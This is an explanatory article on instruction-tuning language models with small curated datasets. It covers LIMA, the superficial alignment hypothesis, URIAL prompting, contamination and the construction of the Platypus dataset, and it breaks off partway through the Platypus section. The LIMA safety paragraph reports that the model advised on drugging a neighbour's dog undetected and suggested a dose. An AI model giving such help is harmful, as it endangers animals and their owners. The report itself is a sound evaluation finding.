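# Fine-tuning language models on small curated datasets: Platypus and the dispute over data quality and quantity

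## How instruction tuning works and how its results are scored

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. The model trains on pairs of instructions and good responses. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of well-chosen pairs work as well as many times more. The central example is Platypus, a family of models that led a public ranking in August 2023 after training on about 25,000 questions. Other researchers doubt that the choice of examples explains such results, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that research was still divided on how much data is best.

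### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters to make the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text more probable. The result is called a base model. It contains a great deal of information, but *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as essentially text-completers. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may produce more questions, as a page of exam questions would.

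Pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open model's training in *Olmo 3*. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, and the instruction tuning of its chat version used 2,152,112 prompts. If each prompt and its response came to a thousand tokens, the instruction tuning data would still be less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, list this contrast among the grounds for thinking that later training adds little to what a base model already contains. The *Olmo 3* figures also show that developers who can afford millions of examples still use them.

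Training on a pair works through a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the reference response a high probability. Write $x$ for the instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. Then

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term uses the probability of one response token, given the instruction and the earlier tokens of the reference response, not tokens the model generated. The instruction itself adds no terms.

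Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of France, and the reference response has two tokens: "Paris" and a marker that ends the response. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and, once "Paris" is in place, gives the end marker 0.8. With natural logarithms the loss is

$$L = -\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916.$$

The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the two probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.157. The program may adjust all the parameters or only a small added set, as in the LoRA method that Platypus used.

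The formula does not measure whether a response is true, so if the reference response had been "Lyon", the same procedure would have made "Lyon" more probable. Length also matters, because a 500-token response contributes 500 terms, while a multiple-choice letter contributes only one or two.

Leaving instruction tokens out of the loss is a convention, and may not be the best one. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on instruction and response tokens, and the usual loss did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The best weights beat it by 6.55 percent on average. That figure overstates the advantage because it compares the best of 35 weightings with a single one, on the same tests used to choose the best.

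### Examples, tokens and epochs

A thousand distinct examples can provide very different amounts of training, depending on how many tokens they contain and how many passes, called epochs, the training program makes over the whole set.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) scheduled 15 epochs of training on 1,000 examples for their much-cited model. The program therefore processes 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 examples. This takes 15,000 training steps if it updates the parameters after every example, or about 469 if it averages the loss over batches of 32 before each update. Either way, the small dataset reduces the work of collecting and checking data, but training takes as much computation as a single pass over 15,000 different examples.

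The number of examples also doesn't show how much text a dataset contains. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used four commercial datasets in which the number of response tokens per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23. Five thousand examples from the dataset with the longest responses therefore contain about as much response text as 100,000 from the one with the shortest.

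Researchers disagree about whether repeating examples can replace adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written-out solutions, with the number of updates fixed at 51,200. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 passes over 400 examples beat one trained for a single pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They had tuned the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) for the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Part of the gap, though, is related to unfinished responses, which usually score zero. After one pass the model finished only 24 percent of its responses within the length limit, compared with 89 percent after 32 passes over a smaller set.

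O'Neill and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. When they replaced a second pass over the same 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones, the loss on held-out text fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. Training for more than about two epochs raised that loss. But a judge's scores for the model's work on the task held steady or rose through eight epochs, and Kopiczko and colleagues likewise saw held-out loss climb while accuracy improved. The two papers disagree more about which measurement matters than about what repetition does. In about half the runs on the commercial tasks, repetition made the models worse at following general instructions. In one case, the share of prompts followed fell from 73 percent after two epochs to 34 percent after eight.

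### Quality and diversity

Curation means choosing, writing or removing training examples to leave a smaller and supposedly better set. "Better" can refer to correctness, detail, difficulty or uniform style, which are separate qualities. "Paris" is a correct answer to a question about the capital of France, but it has no detail. A paragraph on how the French government came to sit there is more detailed and may be wrong. A competition problem is difficult regardless of how well someone solves it. Style is uniform when responses resemble one another in tone and layout. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) lists six dimensions of a good instruction (complexity, clarity, scope, depth, creativity and expertise) and mentions accuracy only in its definition of expertise.

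Kopiczko and colleagues sorted a stronger model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained separate models on the right and the wrong ones. At 16 epochs, training on wrong solutions gave 29.3 percent on the science test, compared with 23.4 percent for right ones. On competition problems from two years, wrong solutions gave 40.0 percent to the right ones' 37.3 in one year, and 33.3 to 34.2 in the other. They suggest that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems. If so, difficulty mattered more than correctness, at least for teaching a model to reason at length.

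Diversity is a property of the whole set, not of any single example. A thousand flawless explanations of long division are high in quality but low in diversity. Quality and diversity can also apply to different halves of a prompt-response pair. Zhou and colleagues, for example, wanted prompts that varied widely and responses that were similar in style.

"Quality" can also mean whatever trains a good model. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) defend this definition in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, arguing that data that look excellent to people are of little use if the resulting model is poor. The definition is reasonable as a goal, but it makes "quality beats quantity" true by definition. To test that claim, researchers need a measure of quality they can apply before training.

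Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four measures of data quality. They sorted examples by each measure, cut the list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a model on each part. The ratio of response length to prompt length best predicted low held-out loss, ahead of how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning. Scores from a model judge separated the parts much less clearly, and each run used one random seed. The result may also be partly mechanical, because at a fixed total of tokens, examples with short prompts leave room for more response tokens, and only response tokens enter the loss.

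### What a fair comparison requires

People in this dispute often claim both that a few examples are enough and that it matters which ones are used, but these claims need different tests. Researchers can test the first by comparing a model trained on a small subset with one trained on the whole pool, the larger collection from which the subset comes. To test the second, they need a random baseline, a set of the same size chosen at random from the same pool. If training on the random set works equally well, a small set was enough, but the selection method didn't improve the result.

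In either test, the models compared must share the same base model, or a difference in scores may come from pretraining. The examples must also come from the same pool, or their source changes along with the selection method. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) follows this design. Every method picks 10,000 examples, training and testing are identical, and the comparison includes both the full pool and a random draw. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) drew three random subsets at each size, trained a model on each and averaged the results, so that the baseline did not depend on one lucky draw. They also complain that many papers omit the base model before tuning, which is needed to tell whether tuning helped at all.

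Training effort is the condition that researchers most easily break. Chatterjee and colleagues, whose subject was the loss and not the data, tuned five base models on three sets with these schedules:

| Training set | Distinct examples | Epochs | Examples processed | Updates (batches of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | about 78 |
| Alpaca-Cleaned | 52,000 | 2 | 104,000 | 1,625 |
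| Tülu-v2 sample | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 | about 2,344 |

With the usual loss, all five models had their lowest average score when trained on LIMA. This may not count against small curated data, because the models trained on the largest set also received thirty times as many updates.

Comparing datasets under identical settings can also mislead, because the settings may suit one dataset better than another. Moon and colleagues compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written pairs. They tried two values each for learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, making 16 combinations. The Alpaca examples did better on all three tests under five combinations, and LIMA did under two others. Most earlier studies with 1,000 examples and the same base model had used three epochs, which did much worse than fifteen. Moon and colleagues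 recommend reporting each dataset at the best settings found for it. This takes more computation than using identical settings, but it is the only one of the two policies under which a poor result reflects on the data.

### Accuracy and preference

Accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. MMLU, a widely used test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Other tests compare the model's final number with the correct answer, or use a program to check whether a response followed an instruction, such as one about its length.

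Requests such as planning a holiday or consoling a friend have no answer key, so a judge compares two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is judged better. Ties don't count as wins, so a model with 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses has a win rate of 30 percent, even though its responses were judged at least as good half the time. The judge may be a person or another language model, which is far cheaper. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 comparisons and found that crowd workers agreed with each other 82 percent of the time and with the model GPT-4 78 percent of the time, with half credit when only one of the two declared a tie. This level of agreement does not rule out a shared or systematic bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

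Whether training data look useful can depend on which test is used to score the model. While choosing the data mixture for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added different kinds of data to a base set of 100,000 examples and fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on each mixture. Adding conversations with real users raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a preference test, from 5.8 to 19.2 but barely changed accuracy on a mathematics test, which went from 6.6 to 6.9. Adding mathematics examples instead raised that accuracy to 14.2 but lowered the win rate slightly, to 5.4.

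### Contamination and text similarity

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. The scores alone don't show which student reasoned. Contamination is the presence of test questions, exact or reworded, in a model's training data, including translations and partial paraphrases. The paper classes practice on new questions that merely follow a familiar pattern as a separate problem, because keeping the test secret would not have prevented it.

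*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) identifies instruction-tuning sets as one route by which test questions leak into training data, because these sets often include questions in the style of public tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says contamination should be expected even when developers act in good faith, and adds that years of adjusting methods to raise one popular score have much the same effect as leaked questions. For small datasets, leaks through tuning are more troublesome than leaks through pretraining. Questions that leaked into pretraining affect every model built on that base, so a fair comparison largely cancels their effect. A leaked question in a curated set helps only the model tuned on that set, and with 15 epochs the model trains on it 15 times.

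Decontamination means searching the training data for test questions and removing them. A search for shared runs of words finds copies but misses rewordings, so researchers also compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

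Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If a test question has the vector (3, 4) and a training question has (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by the product of their lengths gives a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96. A training question at (−4, 3) would score 0, because −12 + 12 = 0, and one at (6, 8) would score 1, because it points in the same direction as the test question. The same measure can be used to remove near-duplicates from a pool and to pick examples that resemble a target task. It is a rough measure, because two algebra problems with different numbers and answers can lie very close together. Whoever sets the cut-off must therefore choose between deleting harmless questions and keeping leaked ones.

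A model trained on a small curated set may match or beat one trained on far more data because of how its examples were chosen. The result might instead come from the base model, from more training on each example, from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from a test that happens to favor what the small set teaches.

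## LIMA: 1,000 examples and the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining

In May 2023 Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They named the assistant LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means getting a model to respond as users want. LIMA was trained on very little data and without human ratings, yet raters did not always prefer the best commercial assistants to it, though they usually did. The group also drew a much broader conclusion, that a language model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, which is harder to defend than the experiment itself.

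### How the group chose the examples

Three-quarters of the examples came from community websites. Zhou and colleagues report the counts and average lengths below, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of all response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
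| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

The averages imply a total of about 760,000 tokens, close to the paper's figure of 750,000. The paper describes 250 examples as manually written, but the researchers wrote only 200. They took the other 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and lightly edited some of them. The wikiHow responses were longer than average, so they made up a fifth of the examples but about half of the text that the model learned to produce. The responses that took the most labour made up about a tenth of that text.

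The researchers selected examples from Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, mostly by rule. They sampled the communities fairly evenly and took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and whose top answer scored at least 10. A filter then dropped answers shorter than 1,200 or longer than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person and answers that referred to other answers. wikiHow articles needed little beyond a new opening phrase, because the site's moderators had already checked them. Reddit's readers often vote for jokes, so the researchers picked stories and poems from that site by hand. Stack Exchange and wikiHow supplied 600 of the 1,000 examples, and their curation relied on users' votes, moderation and a few simple filters.

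The researchers wrote their own responses in one tone, and in many they acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were requests for something toxic or malicious, and they refused these partly or fully and explained why.

Choosing when to stop training also took human judgement. As training went on, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange text rose, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses improved. The group therefore used 50 held-out prompts to choose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. The version of LIMA that people rated had processed 5,000 to 10,000 examples, counting repeats, rather than the full schedule's 15,000.

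### Ratings against five other assistants

Crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses and marked one as significantly better, or neither. Over 300 prompts, they rated LIMA's response equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, to that of Google's Bard in 58 percent, and to that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, in 65 percent. These percentages credit LIMA with every tie. A critique posted on an internet forum, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists wins and losses separately:

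| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Counting ties for GPT-4 instead makes it equal or preferable in 82 percent of cases. Raters marked a tie when neither response was significantly better, even if they didn't find the two equally good. The results against DaVinci003 and Bard are close enough for chance to matter. If each prompt counts as one independent vote, LIMA beat DaVinci003 by about 132 to 105 and lost to Bard by about 126 to 99. Two equally good models would show a gap as wide as either of these roughly one time in thirteen.

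Only Alpaca 65B, which the group trained on the Alpaca set, shares LIMA's base model, so that comparison is the fairest of the five. LIMA won it by two to one, with 52 times fewer examples. A small set can therefore beat a larger one of a different kind, but the experiment can't show whether careful selection was the reason, because the two sets come from different sources and there was no randomly selected set for comparison.

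The test prompts also suited LIMA. One group of the researchers wrote prompts for training, and a second group wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. The other 70 came from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had significant contact beforehand and ended up with some shared assumptions. When the researchers examined 50 of LIMA's responses, 43 of the prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format. No test question entered the training data, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense.

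In that audit they judged 25 responses excellent and 19 acceptable, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Seven of the prompts were unlike any in the training data, and they added 13 more of this kind. Of the responses to these 20 prompts, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. LIMA could evidently handle requests unlike its training examples, but 20 responses are too few to measure how much worse it did on them, and LIMA's developers graded the responses themselves.

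LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was only implied. Asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended a medicine and gave guidelines for the dose. *MetaAI* points out that the group did not give the same 30 prompts to the other assistants, so the 80 percent can't be compared with their results. The post also complains that the paper contains no standard tests with known answers. One reader replied that human ratings are generally the better measure, because nobody knows how much of a benchmark score comes from leaked questions. Both have a point, since ratings of new prompts largely avoid leaks, but a rater may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

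### Diversity, filtering and quantity

To find out why so few examples had worked, the group trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples each time because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size. Each model produced five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt diversity, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 from wikiHow. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. wikiHow's prompts all ask how to do something, so the result is consistent with a benefit from varied prompts. But the two sites also differ in subject, length and layout, and Zhou and colleagues concede that differences other than diversity may have contributed.

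The test of filtering is cleaner, because both sets came from Stack Exchange. A model trained on filtered examples scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on the same number of unfiltered ones. The unfiltered set amounts to a random draw from the site, so this is the paper's closest test of curation against a random baseline. It is less clear what the filtering improved. The filter removed short and chatty answers, and ChatGPT, which graded the responses, was told to give the top mark only to those organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The model could have gained the half point by writing longer and tidier answers without being correct more often.

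To test quantity, the group repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to a 16-fold increase, and the grade stayed flat. This is the main evidence that more data of the same kind does not help, but it comes from one source and one grader. Every added example had passed the same filter and had much the same form. Once a model reliably produces well-organised Stack Exchange answers, more examples may not raise a grade that depends largely on clarity and detail, even if the model gets more facts or sums right. The experiment had no test that could have detected such a gain.

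### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success by what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. On this view, instruction tuning teaches the model which of the formats in its pretraining text to use when responding to people. They infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

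If tuning teaches only format, a few examples should be enough, and the experiment tests that prediction. But finding that a few examples are enough does not show that they taught only format, because a model with broad knowledge might also learn a new skill from a few examples. It is also unclear what counts as "enough", since LIMA tied with or beat GPT-4 in 43 percent of comparisons and lost the other 57 percent.

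The group's best evidence comes from conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in 6 out of 10 live conversations the model stopped following the request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Six examples with unusual layouts similarly enabled the model to write a marketing plan with the sections the user named, though none of its training examples was a marketing plan.

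Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model from scratch to keep track of a conversation. More plausibly, the base model could already continue a written dialogue, and the new examples made it do so when a user wrote back. But the same result also shows a limit to "less is more", because a thousand good examples had covered a common use of an assistant badly, and adding the right kind of data fixed it.

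### Alignment by prompting alone

If tuning only selects a format, a suitable prompt should work nearly as well without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked for where tuning changes a model's output. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, write a response by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave its base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

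Over 1,000 prompts, the base model also ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7 percent of positions, and in its top three at 92.2 percent. In a 200-token response, about 16 tokens would fall outside the top three, and the base model would have been unlikely to produce them. Many of these were words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone, order the answer or begin a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts, and they differed less as a response went on.

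These percentages overstate how alike the models are. At each position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, so that text already included every earlier correction. Any two competent models will also predict the same second half of a word or the same "of" after "because". And a few tokens can change the whole response, since "cannot" near the start turns an answer into a refusal and one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong.

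Lin and colleagues then built a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers. The sample answers begin by engaging with the question, list their points where that suits the question, and end with a friendly summary. Language models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, while its officially tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47 but far above the 3.18 it scored with plainly written examples. The researchers add that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and work as agents.

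The method did less well on a broader test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Base model | With URIAL, first answer | Official version, first answer | With URIAL, follow-up | Official version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
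| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on first answers only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The newer and stronger models gained much more from official tuning, which often includes preference training as well as instruction tuning. The comparison therefore shows that a prompt can't replace everything developers do after pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from instruction tuning.

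Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero and added a penalty for repeated tokens. Under those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples at all, and 7.00 with URIAL. A base model can look incapable of following instructions partly because random sampling sometimes picks poor tokens.

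Zhao and colleagues also tested variations of the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full prompt scored 6.95, and the answers without their questions scored 6.83. Replacing the answers with those to other questions of the same kind lowered the score to 6.26, and using answers to different kinds of questions lowered it to 3.73. The model was evidently copying the manner of the answers, much as the hypothesis predicts, although mismatched content also did some harm.

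They then used the same examples both in prompts and for fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples. With more examples, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting levelled off. Fine-tuning also did clearly better on follow-up questions, even though the training examples contained none, which suggests that the model had learned more than the form of the examples.

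### Mathematics and multi-step questions

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on questions with known answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and other copies each on 1,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and multi-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence, such as what government post the actress in a certain film later held.

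| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA-trained model | Judge prefers task-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The mathematics row undermines the kind of evidence that LIMA's reputation depends on. GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's comparison prompt, overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right a third as often as the other. The preferred model wrote like a chatbot, while the more accurate one gave terse sub-questions and sums like those in its training examples. Human raters might have checked the arithmetic, but LIMA's evaluation did not require them to.

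The comparison favoured the task-trained models, whose training questions came from the same source as the test and had the same layout. LIMA also did not claim that general examples would beat mathematics examples at mathematics. But the result does rule out the stronger reading, that any thousand good examples will bring out whatever a base model can do. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the result, because the LIMA-trained model received 375 updates (three epochs in batches of 8), more than the original LIMA model had received by its tenth epoch.

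Raghavendra and colleagues next varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to the accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, with $D$ examples and accuracy $P$ in percent, it was

$$P = 19.47 \times D^{1/7.66}.$$

The formula gives an accuracy of about 36 percent for 100 examples, 48 percent for 1,000 and 62 percent for 7,500. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because it would pass 100 percent at around 280,000 examples, but it looks nothing like LIMA's flat line within the range tested. For coding, ten times the data multiplied accuracy by only about 1.1, so whether a thousand examples are nearly enough depends on the task. Contamination probably doesn't explain the upward trend in mathematics, because the researchers found a similar one on GSM1k, a privately held set of new problems.

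They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. This supports the part of the hypothesis that says models learn format from very little data, but contradicts the idea that format is most of what there is to learn.

In a last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. Its score on two-step questions about the events rose from 12 to 37 percent. The score of a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older matters rose from 27 to 55 percent. So fine-tuning can add knowledge, and a model can use some of it in reasoning. This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues restate it, that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues had written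 "almost entirely", and a result from 100 news events is only weak evidence against that claim.

Other critics have tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model gains when tuning can change only its final layer, which turns internal calculations into token probabilities. These gains were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but they left a gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* calls the hypothesis wrong. It cites the long written-out reasoning of recent models, which looks like a style but changes what the models can do.

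### Shortest programs

By 2026 the dispute was partly about terminology, because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced all three terms with one quantity, the length of a computer program.

Take a task $T$, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target score $\delta$, such as 90 percent. The complexity of the task at that score is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

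$$C(T_\delta) = \min \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that must do this unaided would presumably be enormous, because it has to contain everything needed to read English and plan a solution. Now let the program use a model's weights, written $\theta$, without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

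The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first length is large but the second is small once a pretrained model's weights are available.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways, each matching an older argument for the hypothesis. Some programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, some contain a finished LoRA adapter, and the rest contain only a prompt. The length includes the script and the stored data, but not standard software libraries.

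A program can use the model itself to compress text. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predictable text takes very little space. This bit count is the loss from instruction tuning in different units. For example, the two-token answer "Paris" with its end marker, at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, takes 1 + 0.32 = 1.32 bits.

The same method gives a rough size for LIMA's training set. Assume 2 bits per token, as if the model gave each correct token a probability of one in four. The 750,000 tokens then take

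$$750{,}000 \times 2 = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 188 \text{ kilobytes}.$$

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of LLaMA 65B take

$$65 \times 10^9 \times 16 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 130 \text{ gigabytes},$$

or about 700,000 times as much. Anyone with those weights, the compressed examples and an exact training script could in principle reproduce LIMA. Whatever LIMA gained over its base model therefore fits into about 188 kilobytes plus the script. The 2 bits are a guess, but doubling them would hardly change the comparison.

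The measured programs were of similar size or smaller. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, mostly script) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. Much longer programs did not do much better, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the highest scores may take much more information.

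The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best mathematics score, and about 3 megabytes for its best score on following checkable instructions. After its developers had trained it further, extra length beyond 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little difference. This post-training also raised the best scores. The smaller SmolLM3's best mathematics score, for example, rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and post-training makes it reachable with far fewer bits. Developers had included training questions for both tests in the post-training of both models, which could account for some of the effect.

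The largest figure in the study deserves caution. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, which suggests that the program contained a complete new set of weights. The mathematics training data took only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle be more than a thousand times shorter.

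Under the new definition, the hypothesis is consistent with accuracy that keeps rising with more data, because a higher target may need a longer program. The definition also answers the objection based on the final-layer test. For Olmo 3 7B, changing only the final layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy, so failure on that test does not show that the model lacked the knowledge. Researchers can also use the definition to compare prompts, small datasets and adapters on one scale, whereas earlier supporters of the hypothesis had offered each as a separate kind of evidence.

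The new version gives up most of what made the original claim interesting, because a short program need not concern style. At an assumed 150 bits each, 151 kilobytes would hold about 8,000 news items that the base model doesn't know. The new version also doesn't limit how long a "short" program or how low a "high" score can be, so it is hard to see which result would refute it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose to report the whole trade-off rather than fix either number, which is more informative but leaves the hypothesis informal.

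The measured length counts only the finished program and leaves out the data used to find it, which is the most important omission for the dispute over small datasets. In the mathematics experiments, the adapters were trained on all 395,000 available examples, however few bits they took up afterwards. A short program can therefore still require a very large training set to find.

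## Platypus: 25,000 science and logic questions

In August 2023, three researchers at Boston University used tests with known answers, which the LIMA study had lacked, to evaluate fine-tuning on a small curated dataset. In *Platypus*, Lee, Hunter and Ruiz (2023) fine-tuned two Llama 2 base models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 25,000 questions, most of them about science, mathematics and logic. They cited LIMA's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining as one reason to expect that a small dataset would be enough. One of their models ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, but it also included another company's fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the 25,000 questions ranked fifteenth.

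### Building the dataset

Lee and colleagues built their dataset, Open-Platypus, from 11 public ones, most of which dealt with science, programming or logic. The core was MATH, a collection of competition problems, to which they added longer step-by-step solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset. Two sources, airoboros and OpenAssistant-Guanaco, covered general requests, so the researchers used keyword searches to keep only the science and logic questions. People wrote about 90 percent of the questions in the final set, and language models wrote the rest.

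Lee and colleagues next deleted word-for-word duplicate questions and compared the embeddings of the rest. When two questions had a cosine similarity above 80 percent, they kept the one with the longer answer, reasoning that longer answers probably explain more.

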